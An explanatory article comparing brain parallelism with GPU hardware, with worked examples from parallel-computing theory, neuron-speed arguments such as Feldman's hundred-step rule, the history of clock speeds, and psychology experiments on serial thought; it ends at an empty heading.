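# Does Massively Parallel Hardware Suit AI Research? The Brain Analogy, Its Critics and Forecasts of Brain-Equivalent Computing

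## What makes hardware massively parallel, and how does a brain compare?

A massively parallel computer has thousands or more processing units working on one task at the same time. Today's AI chips work this way and so, loosely speaking, does the brain, where billions of slow cells are active at once. Since the 1970s, researchers have cited this resemblance as a reason to build AI on massively parallel machines. Critics answer that moving data between processors uses up the time saved, that some reasoning has to go step by step, and that brains rely on so many neurons at once only because each neuron is slow.

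### Processors, memory and GPUs

A processor carries out instructions, such as adding two numbers, comparing them or fetching one from memory. A clock sets the pace, and the clock speed is the number of ticks per second, which is three billion for a 3-gigahertz processor. Latency is the delay before a piece of data arrives from memory, and bandwidth is the amount of data that can move per second. A system can have high bandwidth and still have high latency, as a lorry carrying hard disks across a country does.

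For decades, programs got faster because processor clock speeds rose. According to *CME 323*, the notes to a Stanford course on parallel algorithms (Zadeh and Santucci, 2017), this ended at around 3 gigahertz because chips could not shed heat any faster. Manufacturers began to put several processors, or cores, on one chip instead of making one core faster. Zadeh and Santucci class the general problem of automatically converting old programs to run in parallel as NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method for it, so programmers needed new algorithms.

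An ordinary processor chip (a CPU) typically has a few dozen cores at most, each able to run its own program. A graphics processing unit, or GPU, has thousands of much simpler cores that all perform the same operation at each clock tick, on different data. Engineers call this SIMD, for "single instruction, multiple data". It saves circuitry because many cores can share the parts that read and decode instructions. It works well for a job like brightening every pixel of a picture, but badly when every core has to do something different.

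Real GPUs are less rigid than that. The B200, a data-centre chip from the American company NVIDIA, has 148 blocks of cores, and its threads (strands of a running program) run in lock-step only within small groups. According to *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (Jarmusch and Chandrasekaran, 2025), 32 threads had to synchronise on earlier generations before the chip's matrix units could start, which left cycles idle. On the B200, a single thread can start a matrix operation.

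Reading from memory is slower than arithmetic. Each block has a small private store, called a cache, and all the blocks share a larger second-level cache and the main memory. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting How Die Scaling Breaks GPU Fine-grained Scheduling*, timed reads on the B200. The second-level cache took about 364 clock ticks when the data lay in the nearer half of the chip and about 725 when it lay in the farther half. Main memory took about 552 and 920. A core that can do one addition per tick could therefore do hundreds of additions in the time it waits for a single number. GPUs reduce this idle time by keeping many threads in progress, so that some compute while others wait for data. This works only if the task has enough independent pieces.

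### Work and depth

One can calculate how many independent pieces a task has from its work and depth. Work is the total number of operations, and depth is the length of the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. In a diagram with a dot for each operation and an arrow from it to every operation that needs its result, the work is the number of dots and the depth is the longest path along the arrows.

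Summing 1,024 numbers takes 1,023 additions in any order. A program that keeps a running total has a depth of 1,023, because each addition depends on the previous total, so a thousand extra processors would not save a step. If the program adds the numbers in pairs instead, the first round does 512 additions at once and leaves 512 subtotals, the second does 256 additions, and after 10 rounds one number remains. The work is still 1,023 additions, but the depth falls to 10.

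Adding 1,024 numbers takes at least 10 rounds on any machine, because after *i* rounds of two-number operations, a value can depend on at most 2^*i* inputs, as lecture notes from Utrecht University prove. More than 512 processors wouldn't help, because each processor adds two numbers and there are only 512 pairs. The University of Washington's *CSE 332 Data Abstractions* (2012) makes this point about sums in general.

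With fewer processors than that, Brent's theorem brackets the running time. On *p* processors,

work/*p* ≤ time ≤ work/*p* + depth.

The lower bound assumes the work splits perfectly among the processors. For the upper bound, Zadeh and Santucci count the steps in each round. A round with *m* operations takes *m*/*p* steps, rounded up, which is at most *m*/*p* + 1. Over all the rounds, the *m*/*p* terms add up to work/*p* and the ones add up to the depth. For 1,024 numbers on 32 processors, the theorem allows between about 32 and 42 steps. Counting round by round gives 36, which is 28 times faster than one processor. On 512 processors the sum takes 10 steps, which is 102 times faster, but four fifths of the machine's capacity is idle.

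Brent's bound assumes an ideal machine in which any processor can read any memory cell in one step. On a B200, the same read can take hundreds of clock ticks. The bound doesn't account for moving data, which is what the critics complain about.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, described an older, cruder and much better-known version of the same limit while arguing against people who thought the future of computing lay in many linked processors. By Amdahl's count, about 40% of the instructions in production runs were data-management housekeeping, which looked inherently sequential. A dedicated machine might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its original size. Housekeeping alone would then limit the speedup to five to seven times.

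Amdahl also compared the cost of using one processor with the cost of using two. Performance at the time grew roughly with the square of a computer's cost, so doubling the hardware in a single machine would give about four times the performance. Two processors sharing a memory needed 2.2 times the hardware and gave only 1.8 times the performance. On those figures, a single fast processor was the better buy, and it remained attractive as long as clock speeds kept rising.

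The 1967 paper contains no equation. In the formula that now carries Amdahl's name, *s* is the fraction of the running time that is serial, and the rest divides perfectly among *p* processors:

speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*p*).

Suppose 5% of a program is serial. Twenty processors make it about 10 times faster, a hundred make it 17 times faster, and 1,024 make it 19.6 times faster. No number of processors can make it more than 20 times faster, because the serial 5% still takes the same amount of time.

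Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, accepted the algebra and rejected the premise. At Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Gustafson's group had run three physical simulations on a machine with 1,024 processors: stress in a beam, surface waves and unstable fluid flow. Their serial fractions were 0.4 to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula allows a gain of roughly 110 to 200 times. The group reported gains of 1,016 to 1,021. The explanation is that hardly anyone buys a thousand processors to run the old problem. Users refine the grid or add time steps until the job again takes as long as they are prepared to wait. The parallel part grows with the machine, while loading the program and reading the input take about as long as before. So Gustafson held the running time fixed instead of the problem. If *s*′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine,

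scaled speed-up = *p* − (*p* − 1)*s*′.

With *s*′ at 5% and 1,024 processors, this comes to 973.

The speedups of 19.6 and 973 are consistent because the two 5% figures are shares of different things. Five per cent of the run on the parallel machine would be only about 0.005% of the same job on one processor, and putting that fraction into Amdahl's formula also gives 973. Gustafson's point is about how people use large machines, and Amdahl's limit still applies to a problem of fixed size. In AI, a thousand times more processors may allow a far larger network to run in the same time, which is a different benefit from getting the old network's answer a thousand times sooner.

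### Neurons and neural networks

A neuron is a cell that signals other neurons by sending a spike, a brief electrical pulse, down a long fibre to junctions called synapses. There the pulse usually releases a chemical that raises or lowers the receiving cell's voltage. The neurobiologist Liqun Luo, in *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), puts the highest firing rate at about 1,000 spikes per second and the fastest transmission across a synapse at about a millisecond. Neurons are also noisy, accurate to perhaps one part in 100, but a neuron that averages 100 independent inputs carrying the same information can reach about one part in 1,000.

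An artificial neural network is a program that borrows this outline. *Connectionist ideas and algorithms* describes it as many simple neuron-like units joined by weighted connections, with the network's knowledge held in the weights. (The same article emphasizes that people take in a scene in a tenth of a second, or about a hundred neuron-steps.) Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the products. For a whole layer, this amounts to multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers, and the work far exceeds the depth. Multiplying two 1,024 by 1,024 matrices takes about 2.1 billion multiplications and additions, but the depth is only 11, because all the products take one round and adding them in pairs takes ten. Current GPUs have special circuits, which NVIDIA calls Tensor Cores, that each multiply small matrices in a single instruction.

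Training adjusts a network's weights from data; inference is running the finished network. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Most such models are transformers, which process all positions of a given text at once. But they write new text one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the resulting speed limit for the A100, an NVIDIA chip some generations old. A model with about 100 layers needs about 200 large matrix multiplications in a row for every token, and each takes at least roughly 100 microseconds if the chip is used efficiently. One text therefore grows by at most 50 tokens per second, however many other texts the chip is producing at the same time. Newer hardware changes these figures, but the steps must still run in order.

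### A brain beside a chip

The table below compares a human brain with Blackwell Ultra (B300), which has more memory than the closely related Blackwell B200. Its successor, Rubin, has 224 blocks of cores, and NVIDIA says it is already in full production. The memory timings by Fan and colleagues are for the B200 and do not cover Rubin.

Even the number of units depends on what is counted as a unit. The natural unit for the brain is the neuron, and the usual count is 86 billion, as in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Goriely (2024) compared the underlying studies in *Eighty-six billion and counting* and concluded that they do not justify such an exact figure; estimates run from 61 to 99 billion. The nearest counterpart on the chip is the arithmetic core. NVIDIA describes a full design of 160 blocks with 128 cores each, or 20,480 cores in all, but manufacturers switch off blocks with defects.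 Fan and colleagues list 148 working blocks on the B200. Counting synapses instead of neurons, on the view that each synapse does something like one multiplication, would widen the gap between brain and chip about a thousandfold.

The chip's clock speed in the table is inferred from its rated performance. NVIDIA rates a Blackwell GPU at 80 trillion ordinary 32-bit operations per second. If about 20,000 cores each do one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the clock must run at about 2 gigahertz. This figure is only approximate, since a smaller Blackwell workstation card is officially rated at 2.6 gigahertz, and most of the GPUs in *Energy efficiency of a GPU-based computing system for High Energy Physics experiments* (2026) ran 5 to 16% above their official speeds.

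The largest difference in kind between the two is in how their parts connect. Luo gives an average of about 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs per neuron, whereas a transistor has three terminals. Large cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, have many more connections. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* reports about 30,000 synapses for one pyramidal neuron. A GPU core has no dedicated connections to thousands of others and exchanges data with most of them through shared memory. Synapses both transmit signals and store information, as *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* notes, whereas Blackwell Ultra keeps most of its data in 288 gigabytes of memory stacked beside the processor. It reads that memory at up to 8 terabytes per second, and at that speed reading all of it takes 36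 milliseconds.

The signal speed row is the least reliable. Its figure of 13 metres per second for the optic nerve comes from a reader's comment under the essay on clock speeds, and other nerve fibres are slower or faster. In the chip, the speed of light limits a signal to about 15 centimetres per tick, but the delays that Fan and colleagues measured matter more in practice.

*Human Brain/Cloud Interface* puts the brain's power use at 15 to 25 watts and gives an estimate of its total computing that spans a factor of a thousand. NVIDIA's limit for Blackwell Ultra is 1,400 watts. In *Matching Workloads to Blackwell*, Zand, Nguyen and Runesha (2026) tested a server version with a limit of 1,100 watts. It drew 95% of that on an image-recognition transformer built from a few large matrix multiplications. On ConvNeXt-Base, an image network that runs as many small operations, it drew 36% and was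 less than a fifth as fast as the older B200. The researchers could not tell whether the delay in launching each operation or immature software caused this, but either way most of the chip's capacity went unused. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* puts Rubin's power at 2,300 watts, a figure that NVIDIA has not published.

| | Human brain | Blackwell Ultra | Source and certainty |
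|---|---|---|---|
| Number of units | 61–99 billion neurons | 20,480 cores and 640 Tensor Cores in the full design | Goriely; NVIDIA. Neuron count uncertain; chips on sale may have fewer cores |
| Speed of a unit | Typically 1–100 spikes per second, at most about 1,000 | About 2 billion ticks per second | *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*; Nautilus. Chip figure inferred from ratings by NVIDIA |
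| Connections per unit | About 1,000 in and 1,000 out on average | Three per transistor; cores communicate mainly through shared memory | Nautilus. Brain figure good only to an order of magnitude |
| Where memory sits | In the synapses | Caches on the chip; 288 GB in stacks beside it | *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*; NVIDIA. Well established |
| Signal speed | About 13 m/s in the optic nerve | Below the speed of light; about 0.3–0.5 microseconds to read main memory (B200) | Reader's comment, weak; Fan and colleagues, measured in ticks and converted at 2 GHz |
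| Power | 15–25 W | Up to 1,400 W; about 400–1,050 W measured on the 1,100 W version | *Human Brain/Cloud Interface*; NVIDIA; Zand and colleagues. Chip's draw depends on the task |

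## Is the brain's parallelism a reason to build parallel machines for AI?

The argument from the brain to parallel hardware is short enough to set out in full.

1. The brain is the one proven general intelligence.
2. The brain is massively parallel.
3. It is safer to build on a kind of design that has already worked than on an untried kind.
4. So massively parallel machines are a good basis for machine intelligence.

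People who make the argument often leave out the third premise, which has most of the problems. The claim that the brain is the only proven case was easy to defend in the 1980s but is weaker now that language models do much of what only people could do. This barely weakens the argument, since those models also run on massively parallel chips. Critics who hold that thinking goes step by step attack premise 2. They accept that billions of neurons work at once but deny that thought is parallel. Other critics attack premise 3. Some point out that neurons are slow, so the brain may be parallel for a reason that doesn't apply to a machine. Others object to the time and energy needed to move data, since a chip with thousands of processors still lacks the brain's wiring and the brain's success may not carry over to it.

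### The hundred-step rule

Jerome Feldman, a computer scientist at the University of Rochester, quantified the second premise. He and a colleague, Dana Ballard, published the idea in 1982. In *Computational Constraints from Biology*, Feldman (1984) called the small number of sequential steps in intelligent activity the most obvious limit that biology places on theories of thinking.

Feldman, Fanty and colleagues (1987), in *Computing with Structured Connectionist Networks*, derive a limit on how many steps in a row the brain can take in a simple task. People take about half a second to name a picture or to decide whether a sound is an English noun. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond to its inputs. If each response takes 5 milliseconds, half a second allows 500/5 = 100 in a row. The best AI programs of the time needed millions of steps for these tasks and were much less general.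 The limit would be 500 steps at 1 millisecond per response and 50 at 10 milliseconds, still far below millions.

The rule limits whatever the brain does in that half-second to a depth of about 100 steps. If the work comes to a million operations, an average of 10,000 must happen at once. But the million comes from the AI programs, and the brain may use a method that needs fewer operations. The rule shows only that the brain's method takes few steps in sequence. The evidence that it also performs many operations at once comes from observing brains, where a great many neurons are active together.

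In an ordinary computer, a processor fetches instructions and data one after another from a memory that is otherwise idle. Feldman (1986), in *Neural Representation of Conceptual Knowledge*, reckoned that a brain organised this way would be too slow by many orders of magnitude.

A highly parallel method can, however, need more processing units than are available. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. The most parallel way to find straight lines would be to give every pair of fibres its own neuron to check for a line between those two points, so that all the checks happen in one step. Feldman noticed that the brain doesn't have enough neurons for this. A million fibres make about 500 billion pairs, several times the number of neurons in the whole brain. The brain must therefore use a method with fewer units and more steps, and designers of parallel machines face the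 same choice between adding units and adding steps.

### How fast people recognise a picture

The half-second in Feldman's rule includes the time it takes to speak or press a button. In *Speed of processing in the human visual system* (1996), Thorpe, Fize and Marlot found a way to exclude that time. They flashed a previously unseen photograph for 20 milliseconds and asked people whether it contained an animal.

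Schum (2006), in *Speed of processing in the human visual system*, a seminar handout on the experiment, reports that fifteen people aged 22 to 45 each did at least 700 trials. They viewed photographs, half of which contained animals, while holding down a mouse button. They were to let go only when they saw an animal, and to do so as fast as they could. They answered correctly 94% of the time, and their median reaction time was 445 milliseconds, with a range from 382 to 567.

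Meanwhile, electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's electrical activity. For about 150 milliseconds after the flash, the average signal was much the same with and without an animal. Then the two signals separated at the front of the head, where the voltage became more negative on trials without an animal. By that time the brain must have processed the picture enough to distinguish pictures with animals from those without. At 5 milliseconds per step, 150 milliseconds is 30 steps, less than a third of the number Feldman allowed. Some of that time passes before the brain's visual processing begins, and Schum estimates the remainder at about 80 milliseconds, or 16 steps.

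The signals more likely separated because the brain was holding back the response on trials without an animal than because people were getting ready to move their hands. Schum gives two reasons to doubt the movement explanation. The separation did not correlate with reaction time, and activity related to movement starts later, at 300 to 400 milliseconds, and further back on the head.

Fabre-Thorpe, Delorme and colleagues (2001), in *A limit to the speed of processing in ultra-rapid visual categorization*, trained people on a set of photographs for three weeks and found that they categorised the familiar scenes no faster than new ones. The researchers concluded that vision goes through several stages that training cannot compress.

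This is good evidence that one hard task can be done in few sequential steps. Computer vision had struggled for decades with the kind of photograph that these people sorted in a few dozen neuron-steps. But the task was a single yes-or-no question about a picture, and animals have long been under evolutionary pressure to spot other animals. The result gives no reason to expect that planning a journey or proving a theorem takes equally few steps.

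### What counts as a step?

The rule treats one neuron's response as one step, which a critic can fairly question because the number of steps depends on how much each step includes. Ron Mallon, in lecture notes on the argument, gives the example of printing a document. Clicking "print" is one step for the user, but the computer has to print the first letter, then the second, and so on.

The same is true of neurons. By Feldman's figures, a neuron has about 10,000 connections. A processor that handles one connection at a time would need 10,000 operations to imitate a single response, and a million to imitate a chain of 100 neurons. Much of the gap between the brain's hundred steps and a program's millions therefore comes from counting different things. The brain is still parallel, because a neuron's inputs arrive together, but some of the parallelism is inside the cells.

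A more famous reply came in 1988 from the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn. They held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols according to rules, much as in a conventional program, and were defending this view against the connectionists, who favoured neural networks. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, quote their verdict that the 100-step rule excludes only the "absurd" idea that brains implement thought in the same way as electronic computers do. On this view the rule constrains the hardware and leaves the organisation of thought open. An ordinary computer can run a program one step at a time even though most of its circuits have electrical activity at every tick. Fodor and Pylyshyn also doubted that spikes are always the right events to count. If faster chemical or electrical events inside neurons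 do some of the computing, the limit could be well above 100 steps.

Chater and Oaksford answered with an example. One way to add two numbers is to repeatedly subtract 1 from the second and add 1 to the first until the second reaches zero. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in under a second, but this method would take a million steps. So they cannot be using it, and we have learned something from the rule about how people think. The rule would still exclude this method if the limit were raised to 1,000 or even 10,000 steps.

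The example is correct, but counting is a slow way to add. Adding column by column, as children learn to do at school, takes seven steps for these numbers and uses symbols and rules just as counting does. The rule excludes slow methods, and some symbolic methods are fast. Mallon makes the related point that a symbolic system can be built to do many operations at once.

For anyone choosing hardware, Fodor and Pylyshyn's reply is close to a concession. They objected to drawing conclusions about the mind from the speed of neurons, but they did not dispute premise 2, which is only that the brain's hardware is massively parallel.

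### Building hardware on the brain's plan

Eugene Leitl argued for Premise 3, about safe bets, on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. In *Re: Let's hear Eugene's ideas*, Leitl (2000) wanted to start from biology because it works, so "we don't have to sample the space of duds, which must be huge". Most possible designs for an intelligent machine would presumably fail, but the brain's design succeeded.

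Leitl drew in particular on the brain's pattern of connections, in which neurons have many links to their neighbours, some to cells at middling distances and very few to cells far away. Leitl's hardware would go further and, in its basic form, have only local links. It was to be a cellular automaton, a grid of simple cells that each update their state based on the states of the cells next to them. If each processor in a three-dimensional lattice handles one block of cells, it has to exchange only the states of the cells on the block's surface with the processors around it. A block of 100 × 100 × 100 has a million cells, of which about 6% are on the surface. Adding blocks makes the machine larger without changing that percentage, so each update takes about as long as before.

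Leitl sketched a version using the chips of 2000. A thousand signal-processing chips, each with about a megabyte of memory, would hold a billion cells in a tower-sized case, draw 2 to 5 kilowatts and update perhaps 100 times a second. Leitl expected custom silicon to fit almost a billion cells on a single 300-millimetre wafer and change their state up to 100 billion times a second, if the heat could be removed.

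Signals take a long time to cross a large machine if each cell is linked only to its neighbors. In a cube of 1,000 cells on each side, a signal that moves one cell per update needs about 1,000 updates to cross from one face to the opposite one. At 100 updates per second, that takes ten seconds. A person in Thorpe's experiment let go of the mouse in half a second, in which time the signal would travel only 50 cells. To address this, Leitl suggested letting any cell send messages directly to any cell in an adjacent processor's block. With ten blocks along each side, a signal could then cross in about ten updates, or a tenth of a second. The machine would no longer be purely local, but the brain also has a few long-distance connections, and they matter a good deal.

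In September 2001 Leitl put the general claim more strongly, arguing that an intelligent system would use masses of parallel hardware because "a primate brain is not a particularly idle place". Rogers (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, replied that such a system had no operating system and little suitable hardware to run on. Manufacturers found it far cheaper to connect many copies of existing computers and make small changes to existing software. Leitl (2001), in *Re: Hawking on AI dominance*, agreed that these clusters were excellent value but thought them good only for prototypes. Leitl thought the real fault was the division of a computer into a processor that does the computing and a memory that only stores data, which forces data through the processor piece by piece.

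That is Feldman's complaint about idle memory again, and the division remains in today's GPUs. Rogers's point was about money, and the history of computing has mostly supported it. A design that works in the brain may still be too expensive to manufacture.

### The objection that neurons are slow

A more damaging objection is that the brain had to be parallel because its cells are slow. Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, so a brain must use many of them at once to recognise a predator in time. An engineer whose components switch billions of times a second does not face the same constraint.

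Hans Moravec, a roboticist who had forecast when computers would match the brain, made this objection in 1998. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, Hanson (1998) had pressed him on whether computer power sets the pace of AI. Replying to Anders Sandberg, another commentator, Moravec wrote that the brain is stuck with "shallow masses of very slow components", which limit the solutions open to it. Robots escape that limit because they have fast serial processors. "Shallow" here means roughly the same as low depth. A brain that must act within half a second cannot use any method that needs ten thousand steps in a row, while a 2-gigahertz processor can take a billion steps in that time.

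*Cached Thoughts* suggests how this limit might have shaped human thinking. Someone who had to program a hundred billion processors, each running at 100 steps per second, would store as many answers as possible and look them up instead of recomputing them. The essay's guess is that most of human cognition consists of such lookups. If that is right, an AI builder who copies the brain's hardware may also be copying a workaround for slow parts.

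In 1987, Feldman and colleagues granted that electronic switches were a million times faster than neurons but argued that wiring was the harder problem. A neuron connects to thousands of others, while a component on a conventional chip rarely fed even six. They expected nature's parallel solutions to stay useful to engineers for the foreseeable future. But the wiring problem also supports the critics, because if much of the brain's power comes from connections that chips can't reproduce, a parallel chip is less like a brain than one would expect from its number of processors.

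### How many neurons can one fast processor imitate?

A fast processor can use the brain's methods by simulating many slow units in turn. In each round, it does the first unit's operation, then the second's, and so on through the last. It loses no speed if it finishes the round before the slow units would have. This is the single-processor case of Brent's theorem, in which the running time equals the work, meaning the total number of operations.

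Researchers can describe a task in parallel terms without building parallel hardware for it, as Feldman and colleagues routinely did. One of their networks modelled the Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two readings. The network had 26 units and 138 links, with one group of units for each reading. Units that agreed excited each other and inhibited their rivals until one reading won. The researchers thought that only a parallel description captured the flip so clearly. But they ran their networks on a simulator written in the ordinary programming language C, which handled each unit and each link with a separate function call.

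With 26 units this is easy. To see how far it stretches, suppose that a 2-gigahertz processor can handle one signal at one synapse per tick. On Feldman's figures of 10,000 connections per neuron and 100 spikes per second, each neuron produces a million such signals every second. The processor can keep up with

2,000,000,000 / (10,000 × 100) = 2,000 neurons.

Most neurons fire less often than that. At one spike per second, the same processor could cover 200,000 of them. Sandberg's figures from the exchange with Moravec give a similar result. Sandberg grouped the cortex's 30 billion cells into columns of about 100 and arrived at 10^16 spike events per second. At one instruction per event, a 2-gigahertz processor could cover about 6,000 cells.

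A brain of 100 billion neurons would therefore need somewhere between 500,000 and 50 million of these processors. A 2-gigahertz processor is 20 million times faster than a neuron firing 100 spikes per second, but that is far too little for one processor to handle the brain's 10^15 or so synapses. The estimate also favors the processor, because it assumes that memory supplies the strength of each synapse within one tick, while a read from main memory on a B200 takes hundreds of ticks.

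In the reply to Sandberg, Moravec denied that counting neural events is a useful way to measure computation: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". A program that gets the same result by a better route need not imitate any neurons. This is fair, so the sum above cannot prove that AI needs parallel hardware. Moravec also bet that robots would do better with control methods more specialised than neural networks. That bet has gone badly, because neural networks have become the standard method in AI. The fast processor therefore does have an enormous number of simple, independent operations to get through.

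### Heat

In 1998 Moravec could also expect serial processors to keep getting faster. Heat ended that a few years later because of how transistors switch.

Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small amount of circuitry. This takes energy proportional to the square of the voltage, and the power is that energy multiplied by the number of switches per second. Transistors need a higher voltage to switch faster, so a faster chip uses more energy per operation as well as doing more operations per second.

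Suppose an engineer halves a processor's clock speed and can halve its voltage too. Each operation then uses a quarter of the energy, so two of these slower processors do as many operations per second as the original with a quarter of the power. Real chips save less than this, because transistors become unreliable at low voltages and leak current even when idle, but many slow units still use less energy than one fast unit if the work can be divided among them.

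For a long time chipmakers could avoid the choice. Smaller transistors worked at lower voltages, so each generation of chips could run faster without getting much hotter. This ended in the mid-2000s, when leakage current nearly stopped voltages from falling. Intel's 8086 processor ran at 5 megahertz in 1978 and its Pentium 4 reached 3.8 gigahertz in 2004, a 760-fold rise. At that pace, Intel's desktop processors would have reached about 600 gigahertz by 2024, but the fastest one reached 6.2 gigahertz, and only in short bursts.

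Moravec's own figures undercut the idea of a robot run by one fast serial processor. In the 1998 exchange, he estimated that full human performance would require 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). A 6-gigahertz processor that completes four instructions per tick delivers 24,000 MIPS, so the robot would need more than 4,000 of them. It would still need a parallel machine if the estimate were off by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

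Chips built for AI have moved further from the single fast processor. A calculation published with *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, based on the rated performance of NVIDIA's pre-Blackwell H100 chip, gives about 564,000 units that each multiply and add once per tick. The chip runs at 1.755 gigahertz, less than a third of the speed of that desktop processor, but its many units make up for the slower clock. Heat limits the speed of silicon and cell chemistry limits the speed of neurons, though silicon's limit is millions of times higher. In both cases, the parts stopped getting faster while there was still room to add more of them.

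### What the brain can prove

The brain proves that massively parallel hardware can support intelligence. Thorpe's experiment also shows that the brain needs no more than a few dozen neuron-steps in a row to recognise an animal in a photograph. But neither proves that parallel hardware is best. Evolution never had gigahertz components to try, so their absence from the brain is no evidence about whether a few fast processors would have done better. Today's machines use many processors because of the physics of chips, and that choice would be just as reasonable if neurons worked one at a time.

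In Foresight Institute's *HEPP*, whose title stands for "human-equivalent processing power", J. Storrs Hall applies Amdahl's law to intelligence as a whole. If intelligence is a strongly serial task, all the processors on a modern chip won't help much. Otherwise they will, and the hardware for AI is "basically here". Hall thinks the second case is more likely, and gives the brain's parallelism as one good reason.

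The other reasons concern the kinds of computation involved, not neurons. Much of what brains do is vision and geometric thinking, which resemble the graphics work engineers designed GPUs to do. Many AI methods depend on search, such as working through possible chess moves, and a program can divide a search among processors. Others use statistical calculations like those scientists were already running on GPUs.

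Hall was right that GPUs would suit AI. But a list of tasks that divide up well doesn't show that intelligence in general does, because under Amdahl's law the overall speedup is limited by any tasks that don't, and the list leaves those out. The most obvious candidate is deliberate reasoning, in which a person works something out one thought after another.

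## Is human thinking itself parallel or serial?

Human perception processes a whole scene in parallel, but deliberate thought seems to be serial. People can categorize a photograph within 150 milliseconds, yet they have trouble choosing two button presses at the same moment. The brain is therefore a precedent for serial thinking as well as for parallel hardware, and the analogy supports different machines depending on which of the two an engineer copies.

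### Two decisions in quick succession

Psychologists test this by giving people two easy tasks that overlap. The person hears a tone and presses one of two keys with the left hand, depending on whether the tone is low or high. A moment later a letter appears, and the person makes a similar choice with the right hand. When the gap between tone and letter is long, people answer both at their normal speed. As the gap shrinks, the second answer takes longer, even though the tasks use different senses and different hands.

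Psychologists call this delay the psychological refractory period. *Central as well as Peripheral Attentional Bottlenecks in Dual-Task Performance* puts it at several hundred milliseconds. *Inter-Individual Differences in Executive Functions Predict Multitasking Performance* reports that it can reach half a second or more, which at 30 miles per hour would add about 7 metres to a driver's braking distance.

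The best-known explanation is the central bottleneck, which the psychologist Harold Pashler championed. Each task has three stages: perceiving the signal, choosing the response and making the movement. The brain can perceive a signal or make a movement for one task while it works on another, but it can choose only one response at a time.

Suppose the three stages take 100, 300 and 100 milliseconds, so either task alone takes 500. The letter appears 50 milliseconds after the tone. The brain has perceived the letter by 150 milliseconds after the tone, but is busy choosing the response to the tone until 400. It therefore starts choosing the response to the letter 250 milliseconds late, and the second answer takes 750 milliseconds instead of 500. If the letter appears 100 milliseconds later, the delay is 100 milliseconds shorter. With a gap of 300 or more, there is no delay.

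The account also makes a less obvious prediction about what happens when the experimenter dims the letter so that perceiving it takes 80 milliseconds longer. With a long gap, the second answer comes 80 milliseconds later, but with a 50-millisecond gap it comes no later than before, because the extra time falls within the wait. Making the choice itself harder slows the second answer at every gap. *Delays without Mistakes* calls experiments that use this logic the most convincing evidence for the bottleneck. They place the delay between seeing and moving, so slow perception or slow movement can't be the cause.

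### Is the bottleneck real?

Some psychologists think that the brain divides a limited capacity between the two choices instead of making one wait. With an even split and no gap, each choice in the example would take 600 milliseconds instead of 300, so the first answer would slow down too. *The working memory costs of a central attentional bottleneck in multitasking* reports that the first answer is usually largely unaffected. This result fits a bottleneck, but it may not rule out sharing, because experimenters normally tell people to give the first task priority, as *On the importance of Task 1 and error performance measures* describes. People who follow the instruction might give the first task all their capacity, in which case the two theories predict the same thing.

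Alternatively, people may be able to make both choices at once but prefer not to. *Sequential adjustments of task-pair control in dual-task contexts* contrasts this strategic account with Pashler's, in which the limit is part of the brain's structure.

Others hold that practice can remove the delay, at least for easy pairs of tasks. Even if it does, the choices may not have become parallel. If practice cut the choosing stage in the example from 300 milliseconds to 50, the brain could still make one choice at a time without delaying the response to a letter that came 50 milliseconds after the tone. The experiments leave little doubt that people normally make such choices in sequence, but it is less clear whether they have to.

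### Ten bits per second

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024), two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, studied the limits of thought by reviewing most of a century of measurements to find how much information per second human behaviour carries. A bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so choosing one of eight equally likely buttons takes three bits. Only differences that matter to the task count, which means that hitting a key a millisecond late adds no information.

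Their main example is a skilled typist copying a manuscript at 120 words per minute, or 2 per second. If 32 keys were equally likely, each keystroke would carry 5 bits. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the usual estimate is about 1 bit per character. With five characters to a word, the typist's rate is

2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

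Typists depend on this predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters.

The figure of about 10 bits per second isn't just a result of slow fingers, because taking in information can be about as slow. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits at 11.8 bits per second before he began solving. Rates for other activities range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects in a brief flash, so "about 10" is a rough figure for rates that vary tenfold.

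The senses take in information far faster than a typist produces it. Zheng and Meister estimate that one cone, a light-sensitive cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits per second. The six million cones in one eye can therefore transmit about 1.6 gigabits per second, over 100 million times the typist's rate.

This comparison measures the two rates differently. The figure for the eye is the most its cones could transmit if each carried independent information, although neighbouring cones usually receive similar light, whereas the typist's figure leaves out everything predictable. Zheng and Meister estimate that the optic nerve carries at most 100 megabits per second after the retina has compressed the picture. That is still ten million times the typist's rate, so there is still a large contrast, even though its exact size means little.

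The brain can do a lot of computing while producing information slowly. A chess player who thinks for five minutes and then picks one of 32 equally likely moves has produced 5 bits, a sixtieth of a bit per second, and may have thought very hard. A low rate also doesn't show that thought is serial, since ten parallel streams of one bit per second would total only ten bits per second. Better evidence for serial thought comes from the two-task experiments and from studies of chess, in which even grandmasters examine possible moves one after another.

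### What the figure leaves out

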